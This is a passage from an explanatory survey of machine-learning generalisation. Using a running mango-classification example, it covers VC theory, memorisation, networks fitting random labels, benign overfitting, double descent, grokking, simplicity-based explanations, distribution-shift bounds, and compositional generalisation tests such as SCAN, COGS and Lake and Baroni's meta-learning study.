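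A class can also be too small. If the good mangoes form a ring with bad ones in the middle, even the best rectangle will misclassify many mangoes, and more data will not help. Such a class *underfits*. A class that is too flexible *overfits* by following accidents of the sample. Engineers traditionally looked for a compromise between the two, often through *regularisation*, which penalises complex models and so accepts a slightly worse fit in exchange for a simpler model.

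### Classes, algorithms and typical behaviour

VC theory is about the class of available models, and its guarantees hold whichever model an algorithm picks. Theories of *stability* are about the algorithm instead. An algorithm is uniformly stable if replacing any one training example changes the resulting model's error on any case by at most a small amount $\beta$. Its expected gap is then also at most $\beta$, because a model that hardly depends on a particular mango tends to do about as well on that mango as on a new one.

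Ilievski and colleagues describe the statistical physics of learning, which Biehl presented at Dagstuhl, as the study of the typical properties of learning algorithms with many adjustable parameters. Physicists assume a particular distribution of cases and calculate the average error of a large network, much as they can calculate the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. This method can predict how error falls as data accumulate, which a worst-case guarantee usually cannot, but the prediction depends on the assumed distribution.

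### Where memorisation ends

Ilievski and colleagues, paraphrasing the information theorist Thomas Cover, write that generalisation begins where memorisation ends. They draw this general lesson from the classical theory, and explain that a system can generalise only if its capacity to memorise is limited.

Rectangles show why this is attractive. If the shopper has only the four mangoes in the diamond, some rectangle will fit them whatever their labels, so a perfect fit gives her no reason to trust the rectangle. With five or more mangoes, rectangles cannot fit every labelling, so a perfect fit begins to count as evidence. Cover's own 1965 result concerned units like the one trained on Aldo's days. A unit with six weights can fit exactly half of all labellings of 12 points, provided the points have no special alignment. A unit with many more weights can fit nearly all labellings when there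 are clearly fewer than two points per weight, and almost none when there are clearly more.

This reasoning shows that limited capacity brings a guarantee, but not that a model with unlimited capacity must do badly. Large neural networks are the main reason to doubt that it must.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, and replaced all the training labels with random ones. The new labels had no relation to what the photographs showed. A network with limited capacity would have made many training errors. The table gives their results for four networks trained without the usual forms of regularisation.

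| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100% | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

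All four networks could memorise almost the entire training set, and fitting random labels took only slightly longer than fitting true ones. When Zhang and colleagues randomised the labels of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, an Inception network reached 95 per cent training accuracy. Networks could even fit images made of random pixels.

These results show that the classical measures explain little about such networks. VC dimension and a related quantity, Rademacher complexity, both measure the ability to fit arbitrary labels. For networks that can fit arbitrary labels, the resulting bounds on the gap are too loose to be informative. Uniform stability fails because it does not depend on the labels. Inception had a gap of 14 points with true labels and 90 points with random ones, and no measure that ignores the labels can account for both.

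In this experiment, training on random labels produced models that fit pure noise. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, defenders of the classical view can therefore no longer argue that gradient descent reaches only a small part of what a network could represent. Appealing to regularisation does not save the classical view either. Using two common forms of it together raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.8 to 89.1 per cent, a useful gain but far too small for regularisation to be the main explanation of how the network generalises.

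The table also shows that Inception and the network with one hidden layer could both memorise the training set, yet their accuracy on new photographs differed by 35 points. A smaller capacity to memorise therefore does not explain why one did so much better than the other.

None of this contradicts the theorems, because finite VC dimension is necessary for a guarantee that covers every distribution, and a network can do well on photographs without doing well on every distribution. But the claim that a system can generalise only if its memory is limited is false.

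Even a network that has memorised noise may have learned something else. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports experiments in which networks were trained first on randomly labelled images and then on fresh ones. The first round sometimes helped with the second because the network had learned properties of the images themselves, but it could also hinder the second when the later layers had become too specialised.

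### Fitting noise and still predicting well

Real labels contain mistakes and random variation, so a model with no training errors has fitted some noise. If it still predicts new cases well, statisticians call this *benign overfitting*. They also call it *benign interpolation*, because "overfitting" already implies bad predictions.

Suppose that colour and softness do not fully determine a mango's quality, so that even the best possible rule is wrong 10 per cent of the time. A model with zero training error then has a gap of at least 10 percentage points, however many mangoes it has trained on. Sterkenburg and colleagues use this argument to show that no bound on the gap can shrink to zero for such a model. Its risk may still be close to the best possible 10 per cent, in which case it generalises well in the sense of having low risk but not in the sense of having a small gap.

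Nearest neighbour shows roughly how much fitting noise reduces accuracy. With a huge number of stored mangoes, the closest one has almost the same colour and softness as the new one. The prediction is wrong when exactly one of the two is an exception to the best rule, which has a probability of 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 per cent. That is worse than the best rule's 10 per cent error rate but much better than guessing. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin described in 2021 how some models that fit noise do better than nearest neighbour. Such a model is the sum of a simple, smooth part that predicts well and a "spiky" part that corrects the fit at each noisy training example. The spikes are so narrow that new cases hardly ever land on one.

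Larger models can also be more accurate on new cases than smaller ones that already fit the training data. In 2019 Belkin and colleagues plotted test error against model size for neural networks, decision trees and other methods. As size increased, error first fell and then rose, as the classical trade-off between underfitting and overfitting predicts. It peaked at about the size at which models could just fit all the training data, then fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. They called this pattern *double descent*. Curth and colleagues have since argued that the second descent disappears for several of the simpler methods if one measures model size properly, but they did not examine deep networks.

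Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces the first reports of double descent to work by Manfred Opper and colleagues in 1989. That work came from statistical physics, which studies typical behaviour. This may be why double descent was first reported there, since worst-case theory gives no reason to expect it.

### Rare cases

Feldman goes further and argues that the best possible learner often *has to* memorise. The argument begins with a definition. The label of training example $i$ is memorised to the extent that the algorithm $A$ gets it right only because the example is in the training set $S$:

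$$\text{mem}(A,S,i) = P[\,h(x_i)=y_i \text{ after training on } S\,] - P[\,h(x_i)=y_i \text{ after training on } S \text{ without } i\,].$$

If the shopper removes any one of the good mangoes from her six, nearest neighbour still labels it good, because another good one is closest to it. If she removes any one of the bad mangoes, nearest neighbour wrongly labels it good. By Feldman's definition, nearest neighbour has therefore memorised the three bad mangoes. The smallest-rectangle algorithm would label any bad mango correctly without having seen it, but if she removes a good one, the rectangle shrinks and leaves it outside. Feldman's definition is about how much a model depends on single examples, so the rectangle has memorised the three good mangoes even though it consists of four numbers and stores none of them.

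Under this definition, the average amount of memorisation across examples and possible training sets equals the expected gap (strictly, the gap when risk is measured after training on one fewer example). A large gap therefore means that the algorithm has memorised many labels.

The argument concerns categories with many rare subtypes. Photographs of birds, for instance, include a few common species in ordinary poses and a long tail of unusual species, angles and backgrounds. In a training set of $n$ photographs, many subtypes appear exactly once. Some of these are so rare that they will probably never appear again, and memorising their labels is useless. Others each make up about one case in $n$, and together they are common enough that ignoring them would cause many errors on new photographs. The learner cannot tell the two kinds apart from a single example, so it should memorise both, even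 though some of the labels will turn out to be useless or wrong.

Feldman gives a numerical example with 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subtypes, whose frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. About 17 per cent of the training examples are the only one of their subtype. With ten equally common classes, the best possible algorithm has a risk of about 15 per cent, and an algorithm that does not fit those single examples has a risk about 7 percentage points higher.

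Evidence from privacy research fits this account. *Differentially private* training limits how much any one example can affect a model, which prevents the model from memorising individual labels. Such models have very small gaps, but they can be less accurate. In one comparison that Feldman cites, they were 82.7 per cent accurate on photographs of house numbers, against 92.8 per cent for the same models without the restriction. Rare cases may not account for the whole difference, because privacy methods may also lower accuracy in other ways, such as by adding random noise to training.

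The argument requires that the learner cannot work out a rare case's label from the other examples, and that the label is more likely right than wrong. Feldman agrees that memorising a mislabelled photograph can do harm if most of its neighbours are correctly labelled. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that a high rate of wrong labels may make memorisation harmful, and that it is unclear how closely theoretical settings of this kind resemble typical datasets. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare cases can also help a model handle new combinations of their features.

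In these conditions, memorising a case is part of how a model generalises. A birdwatcher who has seen one hoopoe and remembers its name can recognise the next one.

### Grokking

A network can go from only memorising its training examples to predicting new cases well while its training error stays at zero. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found this in *Grokking*, using small arithmetic tables. One table covered division modulo 97, which uses the whole numbers from 0 to 96 and keeps only remainders after dividing by 97. Modulo 7, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7.

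Power and colleagues trained a transformer with about 400,000 weights on half of the 9,312 equations in the full table and tested it on the rest. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could not use the digits or the order of the numbers. It fitted the training equations almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps, but after 100,000 steps there was still very little sign that it could solve the others. Its accuracy on these then rose, and was close to perfect after nearly a million steps. Power and colleagues call this *grokking*, from a science-fiction word for deep understanding.

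The time the network took to generalise depended on the amount of training data. In another task, when the training set contained 25 to 30 per cent of the table, removing one percentage point of the table from it raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rose more or less together. For some tables, the network did not generalise within the allotted time. With $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97, for example, it memorised the training equations but did not generalise even when trained on 95 per cent of the table.

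An engineer who had stopped the division experiment after 50,000 steps would reasonably have concluded that the network could only memorise. Further training on the same data barely changed the network's training error but led to a very different product. In networks trained on addition, Power and colleagues found the number symbols arranged in circular patterns, which match the way modular arithmetic wraps around.

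The size of the weights seems to be part of the explanation. *Weight decay*, a form of regularisation that keeps pulling weights towards zero, more than halved the amount of data the network needed, compared with most other changes to training. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, compared training and test error at different overall weight sizes. Training error was low for all sufficiently large weights, but test error was low only in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data quickly but take much longer to reach the range where it also predicts new cases well. Using this idea, Liu and colleagues produced grokking with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. Weight decay can't be the full explanation, because the division experiment had a very long delay and did not use it.

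Grokking also occurs outside neural networks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts from similarity to known cases. They suggest that it may occur in any method whose search is guided by both error and complexity.

### The explanation by simplicity

When many models fit the training data perfectly, something other than fit must determine which one training produces. According to most current explanations, training tends to produce simple models, and simple models predict well.

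Linear models provide a clear example of such a preference. Suppose a program predicts a mango's sweetness by multiplying its colour and softness by one weight each and adding the results. Its only training example has colour 1, softness 1 and sweetness 1. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit it perfectly, such as (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) or (100, −99). Gradient descent that starts from zero always changes both weights equally here, so it ends at (0.5, 0.5), the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, even though nobody programmed it to prefer that solution. Zhang and colleagues suggested that something similar might help to explain deep networks, but acknowledged that it does not explain why some network designs generalise better than others.

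Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that such preferences exist but argue that calling them "simplicity" hides a missing step in the explanation. In the classical theory, simplicity is a property of a whole class of models, and a theorem connects it with a small gap. A small class made up entirely of complicated models gets the same guarantee. The new explanations treat simplicity as a property of a single model, such as small weights, smoothness or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects any of these properties with good predictions.

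They add that the simplicity of a single model depends on the language used to describe it. The mango example has the same problem. If the shopper measures softness from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the training example becomes (1, 10), and gradient descent ends with weights of 1/101 and 10/101. For a mango with colour 1 and softness 0, the first model predicts a sweetness of 0.5 and the second predicts about 0.01. Each model has the smallest weights that fit the training example in its own units, and both fit it equally well.

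Wilson had already set out what is probably the best reply. He recommends combining a very flexible class of models with a *soft inductive bias*, a preference for some models that does not exclude the others. For example, a polynomial with terms up to $x^{150}$ can fit pure noise, but if training penalises the higher powers more heavily, it will fit a straight line when the data lie on one. This is benign interpolation without a neural network. Wilson and Izmailov had earlier used Gaussian processes to reproduce the experiments in which Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels.

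Wilson also appeals to a theorem about individual models. Before seeing the data, give every model $h$ in a list a weight $P(h)$, with the weights adding up to no more than 1. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model satisfies

$$R(h)\ \le\ \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

The list of models may be infinite. With 2,120 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, a model's risk is at most 3 percentage points above its training error if its weight is 1/2, 5 points if its weight is 1/1,000, and 41 points if its weight is $2^{-1000}$. Wilson bases the weights on how far a computer can compress each model, so a model that compresses to a short file gets a strong guarantee. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) contains an earlier version of the theorem. More elaborate versions, known as PAC-Bayes bounds, apply to distributions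 over models.

Large networks must be compressed severely for the simple bound to be informative. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the bound gives no information about a model whose compressed file is larger than about 18 kilobytes, while the Inception network in the table would normally take up about 6.6 megabytes. Researchers have obtained informative results with more refined methods. Wilson cites a bound by Lotfi and colleagues showing, with at least 95 per cent confidence, that a network with millions of weights had an error of no more than 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10. Such bounds also distinguish networks trained on true labels from those trained on random ones, which Zhang and colleagues had said any good measure must do.

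Sterkenburg and colleagues reply in a footnote that these bounds are tight only if the models that fit the data happen to be compressible under the chosen weights, which is an assumption about the problem. This seems right. The theorem holds for any choice of $P$, including one that favours the longest files, so its proof makes no use of simplicity. But their statement that no theorem connects single models with good predictions is too strong if it covers this one, because the theorem does limit the risk of a single model. It does not explain why networks trained on real photographs can be compressed so much.

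That remaining question is partly about networks and partly about the world. In networks, gradient descent may matter less than Zhang and colleagues thought. Wilson describes an experiment in which Chiang and colleagues used no gradient descent, but drew weights at random until they found a network with a low training error. The networks they found generalised competitively. Models that fit the data and predict well may take up much more of the space of possible weights than models that fit the data and predict badly. Wilson also reports that larger networks often compress to smaller files after training than smaller networks do, though why is an open question.

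For this explanation to work, real data must have patterns that are simple in the relevant language. Batterman and Woodward argued in 2025 that photographs have specific statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to exploit. Teney and colleagues found that the usual preference for simplicity suits images but suits some other problems less well, such as learning from tables of data. This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems, which rule out a preference that works for every problem.

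### Generalisation without probability

Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, question an assumption shared by all the theories so far. Nobody can check, even in principle, that past and future data are independent draws from one distribution. They propose to begin with two actual samples, the old data and some new data, and to look for bounds of the form

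$$\text{error on new data} \ \le\ \text{error on old data} + \text{dissimilarity of the two samples}.$$

One of their results applies to models like the sweetness predictor, which fit the old data exactly with the smallest possible weights. Let $f_{\text{old}}$ be that model, and let $f_{\text{both}}$ be the smallest-weight model that fits the old and new data together. The average squared error of $f_{\text{old}}$ on the new data is then at most

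$$D^2\,\big(\|f_{\text{both}}\|^2-\|f_{\text{old}}\|^2\big),$$

where $\|f\|^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. The number $D$ measures how strongly a model can respond to the new cases while giving zero for all the old ones.

In the sweetness example, $f_{\text{old}}$ has weights (0.5, 0.5). Suppose the new mango has colour 1, softness 0 and sweetness 1. The model predicts 0.5, so its squared error is 0.25. Fitting both mangoes requires weights of (1, 0), which raises the sum of squares from 0.5 to 1. A model that gives zero for the old mango must have equal and opposite weights, so $D^2$ is 0.5. The bound is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which equals the actual error. If the new mango's sweetness had been 0.6, weights of (0.6, 0.4) would have fitted both mangoes, and the bound and the error would both have been 0.01.

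This makes the assumption behind the appeal to simplicity much more definite. Preferring small weights works well when the new data can be fitted without making the weights much larger. The shopper cannot check this in advance, because $f_{\text{both}}$ depends on mangoes she has not tasted yet. Raginsky and Recht therefore add statistical assumptions at the end, to describe when the bound is small on average or with high probability. They also acknowledge that some existing methods, including PAC-Bayes bounds, cannot easily be rewritten in this way. The inequality itself holds wherever the new mangoes come from, even if the shopper switches to another orchard, although the right-hand side may then be large.

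## Cases of a new kind: shifted data, new combinations and new tasks

When the shopper switches to another orchard, her rectangle still labels every mango, but its risk of 12 per cent held only for the first orchard. A difference between the distribution a system learned from and the one it is later used on is a *distribution shift*, and cases from the new distribution are *out-of-distribution*. According to Ilievski and colleagues, nobody has a guarantee that covers such cases in general. Any guarantee needs an assumption about what has stayed the same.

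### Shifts in inputs, labels and the relation between them

Let $x$ be a mango's colour and softness, and $y$ its quality. Their joint distribution can be split in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y).$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the chance that a mango with a certain appearance is good, and $p(x \mid y)$ describes the appearance of good mangoes or of bad ones. Each factor can change while the factor it is multiplied by stays fixed.

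| Kind of shift | Changes | Stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift (inputs) | $p(x)$ | $p(y \mid x)$ | The new orchard sells no extremely hard or soft mangoes |
| Label shift | $p(y)$ | $p(x \mid y)$ | A wet summer spoils more of the crop |
| Concept shift (the relation) | $p(y \mid x)$ | $p(x)$ | The shopper starts buying for pickle, which needs hard green fruit |

For the first kind, suppose the new orchard's mangoes are spread evenly over colours from 0.2 to 0.8 and softnesses from 0.25 to 0.75. They occupy 0.30 of the square, which includes all of the 0.12 that the rectangle mislabels, so its risk rises to 40 per cent. The risk rises because the new orchard sells fewer of the bad mangoes that were easy to reject, although the rule still labels any given mango as it did before.

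For the second, suppose that 60 per cent of good mangoes and 20 per cent of bad ones are soft and yellow. In a year when half the crop is good, a soft yellow mango has a 75 per cent chance of being good. If only a fifth of the crop is good, the chance drops to 43 per cent. The shopper should then reject mangoes she would have bought before, even though good mangoes look the same as ever.

The names for these shifts vary. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of work on natural language processing by Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), uses "label shift" for what the table calls concept shift. Their example is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. They point out that if the same input has contradictory labels in training and testing, it is unclear what good generalisation would be. One remedy is to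 add the missing context to the input. If the shopper records each mango's purpose, eating or pickling, as a third feature, the relation no longer changes, and she has a covariate shift instead. The kind of shift therefore depends partly on how she describes the cases.

Covariate shift is also hard to establish when the new inputs never occurred in training. If the second orchard grows purple mangoes, the first has no $p(y \mid x)$ for them, so we can only assume that the relation is unchanged. Rohlfs (2022), in *Generalization in neural networks*, counts the step from photographs to cartoons as a change in the relation between inputs and classes. Hupkes and colleagues follow the common practice of treating a change of domain as covariate shift, and we cannot tell from the photographs which view is right.

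### A bound on error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked what a model's risk on a source distribution $S$ implies about its risk on a target distribution $T$. They proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model $h$ in a class $H$ satisfies

$$R_T(h) \ \le\ R_S(h) + \tfrac12\,\hat d_{H\Delta H} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(2m')+\log(2/\delta)}{m'}} + \lambda.$$

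- $R_S(h)$ is the model's risk in the first orchard.
- $\tfrac12\,\hat d_{H\Delta H}$ measures how different the orchards are to someone who can only use rectangles. Take two rectangles and find how often they disagree about a mango in each orchard. This term is the largest difference between those two frequencies that any pair of rectangles can produce, estimated from $m'$ untasted mangoes from each orchard.
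- The square root allows for the error in that estimate. It shrinks as $m'$ grows, and is larger for classes with a larger VC dimension $v$.
- $\lambda$ is the sum of the two risks of the best joint model, the one rectangle that does best across both orchards.

The proof compares $h$ with the best joint model, $h^*$. In the second orchard, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement there is at most $\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}$ higher than in the first orchard. In the first orchard, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

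For the covariate shift above, $\lambda$ is zero, because the rectangle from 0.3 to 0.7 is exactly right in both orchards. The divergence comes from comparing a rectangle that covers the second orchard's whole range with a rule that labels every mango bad. Their labels differ on 30 per cent of the first orchard's mangoes and all of the second's, a difference of 0.70, and no other pair gives a larger one. With very large samples, the bound is therefore 0.12 + 0.70 + 0 = 0.82. The actual risk is 0.40, so the bound is correct but loose.

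Pickling produces the opposite pattern. Suppose the pickle needs exactly the mangoes that the shopper used to reject. The mangoes are the same, so the divergence is zero, but any rule that classifies a mango correctly for one purpose misclassifies it for the other. That makes $\lambda$ equal to 1, so the bound is at least 1 and doesn't exclude any possible risk. The rectangle's actual risk is 88 per cent.

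The shopper can estimate the divergence without tasting anything, but not $\lambda$, which depends on labels from both orchards. With unlabelled data, she can tell that the new mangoes look different, but not whether the same looks still indicate a good mango. Tasting a few mangoes from the new orchard would help a lot, and Ben-David and colleagues worked out how much weight to give such a small sample against a large one from the old orchard.

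### Outside which distribution?

Strictly speaking, no single mango is out-of-distribution, since one at (0.5, 0.5) could come from either orchard. The term describes where cases come from, and whether it applies depends on how one describes the original source. Mangoes from the second orchard are out-of-distribution if the training distribution is "mangoes from the first orchard", but not if it is "mangoes sold in this town".

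This matters for research because experimenters usually choose the description. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) built more than 700 tests, each leaving one group of materials out of training, such as everything containing magnesium. The main task was to predict formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. On one large database, a graph neural network explained over 95 per cent of the variation in energy in 85 per cent of the tests that left out an element. A much simpler method based on decision trees did so in 68 per cent.

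Most of these tests were easier than they sound. Li and colleagues mapped the materials using the descriptions the models used, and checked whether the test materials lay in regions that the training materials covered. They call a test set *statistically* out-of-distribution if some attribute is distributed differently than in the training set, and *representationally* out-of-distribution if its cases lie outside the covered region. They found that 92 per cent of materials with five or more elements lay within the region covered by materials with fewer elements, although other researchers had presented success on the former as an emergent ability of deep learning.

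Oxygen was a harder case. When Li and colleagues left it out of one database, 87 per cent of the oxygen compounds fell outside the covered region, and the network's predictions for them were about as accurate as always guessing the average. More training data did not reliably help in such cases. On the largest database, training on a hundred times as many hydrogen-free materials made the error on hydrogen compounds five times as large.

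This is somewhat circular, because a neural network's own representation partly determines what counts as familiar to it. Density on the map also predicted errors only roughly. But the dependence on representation seems real. A language model that read descriptions of crystals did well on ordinary test data, but did worst of all the models in most of the tests that left an element out of training. Li and colleagues suggest that it treats each element's name as an unrelated token, whereas the other models describe elements by properties such as electronegativity. An element missing from training would then be an unknown word to the language model, while the other models would place it between two familiar elements.

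CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, was unusually accurate on sketches, paintings and other renditions of objects, and many researchers took this as out-of-distribution generalisation. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) observes that researchers rarely examine the assumption behind such tests. In that study, a model trained without the images that closely resembled the test images still generalised well.

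But about 11 million other renditions remained in the training set. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore distinguish *sample contamination*, where the training data contain the test images or near copies of them, from *domain contamination*, where they contain other images in the same style. They trained CLIP models from scratch on sets of 57 million images and tested them on sets cleaned of images in the wrong style.

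| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample from the web, an estimated 8 to 14% renditions | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The third model loses more than half of its accuracy on renditions when the training set contains no renditions. Its remaining accuracy of 17.8 per cent is still far better than guessing, so CLIP generalises from photographs to drawings, but much less than people had thought.

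If a language model's training data are secret, nobody outside the company that built it can run this check. Hupkes and colleagues use the term *assumed shift* for cases like this, where the experimenter believes that the test differs from the training data but has not verified it. *OODBench* (2026) adds that the boundary of the training distribution is ill-defined for models trained on huge collections of images and text. Researchers can avoid the problem by training a small model on data they control. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a model letter by letter on machine-written children's stories, which should contain essentially no typing errors, and then added errors to a chosen share of the words. The researchers could be fairly sure that the errors were new to the model, but this is only possible with models far smaller than the ones people use.

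### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

Someone who knows the words "purple" and "papaya" understands "purple papaya" on first hearing it. *Compositional generalisation* means handling such new combinations of familiar parts, where the parts were common in training but the combination may never have occurred.

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain this ability. Their argument goes roughly as follows.

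1. Thought is *systematic*. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. We do not find people with just one of these abilities, so the connection needs explaining.
2. The best explanation is that thoughts have parts. Both thoughts contain the same constituents in different arrangements, and mental processes respond to the arrangement.
3. Representations in neural networks do not have parts in this sense. A network may have one unit for "John loves Mary" and another for "Mary loves John", but neither unit contains a piece that stands for John. An engineer could build a network with the first and without the second.
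4. An engineer could also wire a network to imitate a system of symbols that do have parts. The symbol system would then explain the systematicity, and the network would only be the hardware it runs on.

So networks, on this view, either fail as a theory of the mind or merely describe how a brain might implement a symbolic one.

*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) divides the replies into two groups. Some critics reject the first premise, because people are less systematic and less rule-governed than Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed. Others reject the third, because more sophisticated networks can be more systematic. Transformers, for instance, reuse the same weights for every word in a sentence, a design nobody had in mind in 1988.

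The second reply does not fully answer the argument. A network that learns to be systematic shows that networks *can* be systematic, but Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why minds always are. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) makes this objection and concludes that generic networks neither behave systematically nor explain how systematicity could be a fundamental property of minds. Symbolic theories also have trouble explaining why minds are always systematic. A programmer can easily write a grammar that allows "John loves Mary" and forbids "Mary loves John", so symbols with parts do not guarantee systematicity without a further assumption about the rules.

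### Tests of new combinations

Researchers have since turned the philosophical question into experiments. Sinha, Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models*, describe five things to test:

- *systematicity*, or recombining known parts, as in understanding "red car" from "red" and "car";
- *productivity*, or coping with longer expressions, as in going from "A and B" to "A and B and C";
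- *substitutivity*, or giving the same translation when "aubergine" replaces "eggplant";
- *localism*, or how far a phrase's meaning depends only on its immediate parts and not on the wider context;
- *overgeneralisation*, or applying a rule to its exceptions, as in a literal translation of "it's raining cats and dogs".

Most datasets cover the first two. In SCAN, which Lake and Baroni introduced in 2018, a network translates commands such as "walk twice" into actions, here WALK WALK. In one version, the training set contains "jump" only by itself, and the network is then tested on commands such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice". In COGS, which Kim and Linzen introduced in 2020, a network translates English sentences into logical formulas. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) reports that, in the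 original COGS results, transformers scored 96 to 99 per cent on familiar kinds of sentence and 16 to 35 per cent on new ones.

### Lake and Baroni's comparison

People had rarely taken such tests. In their 2023 study, Lake and Baroni taught people an invented language over the internet. Its words stood for coloured circles or for ways of arranging them.

| Instruction | Correct output | Rule |
|---|---|---|
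| dax | red | A colour word |
| wif | green | A colour word |
| lug | blue | A colour word |
| dax fep | red, red, red | "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times |
| wif blicket dax | green, red, green | "Blicket" alternates its two neighbours |
| dax kiki lug | blue, red | "Kiki" reverses the order of what surrounds it |

The participants saw 14 examples, which stayed on the screen, and had to produce the outputs for 10 new instructions without being told the rules. Some of the new instructions required combining functions, as in "wif blicket dax kiki lug", which means blue, green, red, green. Of the 30 people recruited, 25 passed the attention checks.

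The network was a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 small languages of this type, each with its own randomly generated rules. For each language, it received some examples and new instructions to carry out. This is *meta-learning*, or learning how to learn. The network could not succeed by memorising what "dax" means, because the meaning changed from one language to the next. In the final test, its weights were frozen and it had to work out an unfamiliar language from the examples in its input, which is in-context learning.

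| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct outputs that were longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that turned each word into one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Share of errors with "kiki" that kept the original order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The near match in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because Lake and Baroni mixed human-like mistakes into the training data at about the rate at which people made them. More importantly, the most systematic of ten training runs got every instruction right when it gave its most probable answer instead of a random sample. An ordinary transformer can therefore learn to behave systematically without added symbolic machinery. People got a fifth of the answers wrong, often in similar ways, so they are not the perfectly rule-governed thinkers of the first premise.

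Lake and Baroni also applied a version of the method to the older tests. On the "jump" version of SCAN, the error rate was 0.22 per cent, against 99.27 per cent for the same kind of transformer with ordinary training. On new uses of words in COGS, the rates were 0.87 and 6.08 per cent. But the network trained with this method got every item wrong both when SCAN required longer outputs than in training and when COGS introduced new sentence structures.

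They explain the pattern by distinguishing two levels of distribution. A test item can be out-of-distribution relative to the examples of one small language, while the language as a whole is in-distribution relative to the 100,000 earlier ones. Meta-learning works in that situation and fails if the language itself is of a new kind. Woydt and Wüst (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, object that the success then depends on a very narrow definition of meta-learning, and that the 1988 challenge remains unmet. The two sides agree about much of the evidence but disagree about how much practice a learner may have before its systematicity no longer counts as genuine. People have also had years of practice with language, although Lake and Baroni acknowledge that no child learns from a long series of invented grammars.

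According to *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025), several earlier methods achieve near-perfect scores on SCAN and COGS, but they need either extra artificial training data or drastic changes to the network that nobody has shown to work beyond such tests. Both datasets are hard to use for judging current language models, because they have been public for years and their "new" combinations may have been in the training data.

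### Ways of grading novelty

New mangoes, new sentences and new languages differ in how new they are, and researchers have proposed several ways to make that precise.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet ranked systems by the range of situations they can handle. *Local* generalisation covers new cases of a known task from a known distribution, such as more mangoes from the same orchard. *Broad* generalisation covers a wide category of related tasks, including situations the developers did not foresee, without further human help. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would qualify. *Extreme* generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

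Chollet also pointed out that a situation may be new to the system but familiar to its developer, who can build in the solution or supply suitable training data. If an engineer knows that the shopper will soon want to make pickle and adds a rule for hard green mangoes, the program will cope with its first pickling mango, but the credit belongs to the engineer. *Developer-aware* generalisation requires the situation to be new to both, and Chollet based his ARC tests on this idea. By this standard, Lake and Baroni's network did less than it seems. The test language was new to the network, but the researchers had written the generator that produced its training languages and knew what sort of language the test would use.

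The distinction is difficult to apply to large language models, whose developers have not read most of the training data. But developers can still add their own knowledge indirectly. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which developers find a test that a model fails, add relevant data and retrain the model. The next test of the same kind is then no longer new to the developers, even if the model has seen none of its questions.

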